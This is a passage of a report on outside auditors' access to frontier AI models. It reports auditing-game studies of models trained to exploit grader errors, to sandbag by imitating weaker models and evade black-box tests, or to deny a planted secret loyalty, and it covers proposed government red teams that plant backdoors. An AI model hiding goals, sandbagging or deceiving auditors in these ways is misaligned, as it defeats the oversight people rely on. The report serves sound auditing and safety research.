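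Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and tested the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. They want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. This matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams with limited access or resources often miss faults, so finding no risk doesn't mean that the risk is low.

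*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a scale with three levels. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, which correspond roughly to surface, knowledge and budget.

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
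| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

These labels would make reports easier to compare, but each step up the scale changes both columns, so the scale can't separate the value of the weights from that of the documents. It also has no level for an evaluator who has all the documents but can only query the model. That combination is worth trying because it might reveal a lot without risking theft of the weights.

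*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The lowest comes from a time-limited audit, and the highest from continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The highest level would require more than access to a model, since a dishonest company could give the auditors the wrong one.

#### The EU Code of Practice

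The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

The Code says that evaluation teams should have adequate time, computing power and access. This access includes, as appropriate, the model's internal activations, its gradients, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. After release, signatories should also give some independent researchers free access to the most capable versions of their models and those with the fewest safeguards.

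These terms go well beyond an ordinary customer's access. Their weakness is the phrase "as appropriate", which a company could interpret to mean that black-box access is enough. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to give such wording a definite meaning.

#### Government red teams

*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government organise expert teams to periodically try to compromise AI systems at frontier companies, for example by giving a model a backdoor or a secret loyalty to somebody other than its owner. The teams would combine conventional hackers, who can break into a company's network, with machine-learning specialists, who know what to change once inside.

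Such an exercise would measure whether an intruder could tamper with the model while the company was building it, which tests of a finished model can't do. The proposal begins with one or two large volunteer companies. Companies that expect to do well are more likely to volunteer, so the pilot could make the industry look better than it is. *AI Integrity* is also uncertain about how to test for poisoned data in a model's initial training. A realistic attempt might mean spoiling a very expensive training run.

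#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

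Embedded evaluators could follow a model through its training, see tests that the company never publishes and ask engineers what went wrong. But "embedded" only specifies where they work, and evaluators inside the company who weren't allowed to read the training data would know less than a remote team at AL3. Outsiders could check the companies' commitments only if the companies published a list of what the evaluators can read, run and report.

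### Does deeper access change what auditors find?

The best-known direct test is an auditing game, in which one group plants a fault in a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit supposed errors it had learned about in the automatic grader used in its training. One supposed error was that the grader gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

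Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden goal. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the goal.

This is what Casper and colleagues would predict, but the experiment is small. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a 1 in 4 chance that it was the team without the weights. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. The data included documents describing the grader's supposed errors, so searching it well might have been enough. A real company may not have such revealing documents.

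In a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A blue team tried to identify the models that were underperforming. Black-box methods failed because these models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising at first but were also unreliable.

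Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration was enough to make the dishonest models show their full abilities. Some honest models improved too, so improvement did not always show that a model had been hiding its ability. A developer can let evaluators do this training on its own computers without giving them a copy of the weights.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that deeper access always helps. It tests an automated investigator on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, which the models deny when asked. The investigator did best with black-box tools that used another model to write varied questions. Tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator much.

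As with attacks, extra access can't make the best possible audit worse, so the *AuditBench* result shows that this investigator made poor use of its access to the models' internals. The result still matters for anyone planning an audit now, because access to the weights has little value without methods and people able to use it.

In all three studies, the researchers planted the faults themselves. Faults that arise by accident could be easier or harder to find, and nobody can calculate what share of them auditors report, because the total is unknown. Larger games would help most if they randomly assigned teams to levels of access and included a group with the training data but not the weights.

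### Leaks, cost and independence

The most serious objection to white-box access is that someone might steal the weights. Kerckhoffs's principle is little help here, because a company can't recall stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen key, and the thief can run the model without any safeguards.

Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections against leaks. Evaluators could run calculations on the model through a special interface without downloading it, or work in a secure room at the company under a contract with penalties for leaks. The interface greatly reduces the risk of leaks, but it limits evaluators to the operations it supports. It could also let the company see what evaluators are looking for, so the company shouldn't be able to read their queries until the evaluators have finished, except where security requires it.

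Documents can leak too, and an evaluator's notes on a filter's weaknesses might be more useful to an attacker than the filter's design. This is a reason to limit who holds the notes and to delay publishing the weaknesses until the company has fixed them, but not to withhold the design from evaluators.

Cost is easier to deal with, since the deepest audits can be reserved for the models that could do the most harm. This is better than going deeper only when a black-box audit finds something, because the main purpose of deeper access is to find what black-box audits miss. In the sandbagging game, the models that most needed further examination looked harmless from outside.

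Keeping evaluators independent may be the hardest problem. A company that chooses its evaluators, pays them and controls their access can stop inviting the ones who embarrass it. Embedded evaluators face extra pressure because they work alongside the people they are judging. A regulator or a common fund could choose and pay evaluators instead, and fixed terms would make it harder for the company to remove them after a bad report.

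Evaluators also need the right to disclose what access they were refused. A company might have good security reasons for withholding the weights, but readers should know that it withheld them. Casper and colleagues' demand that auditors disclose their access is the easiest of these remedies for companies to adopt, because it doesn't require them to give evaluators any new access.
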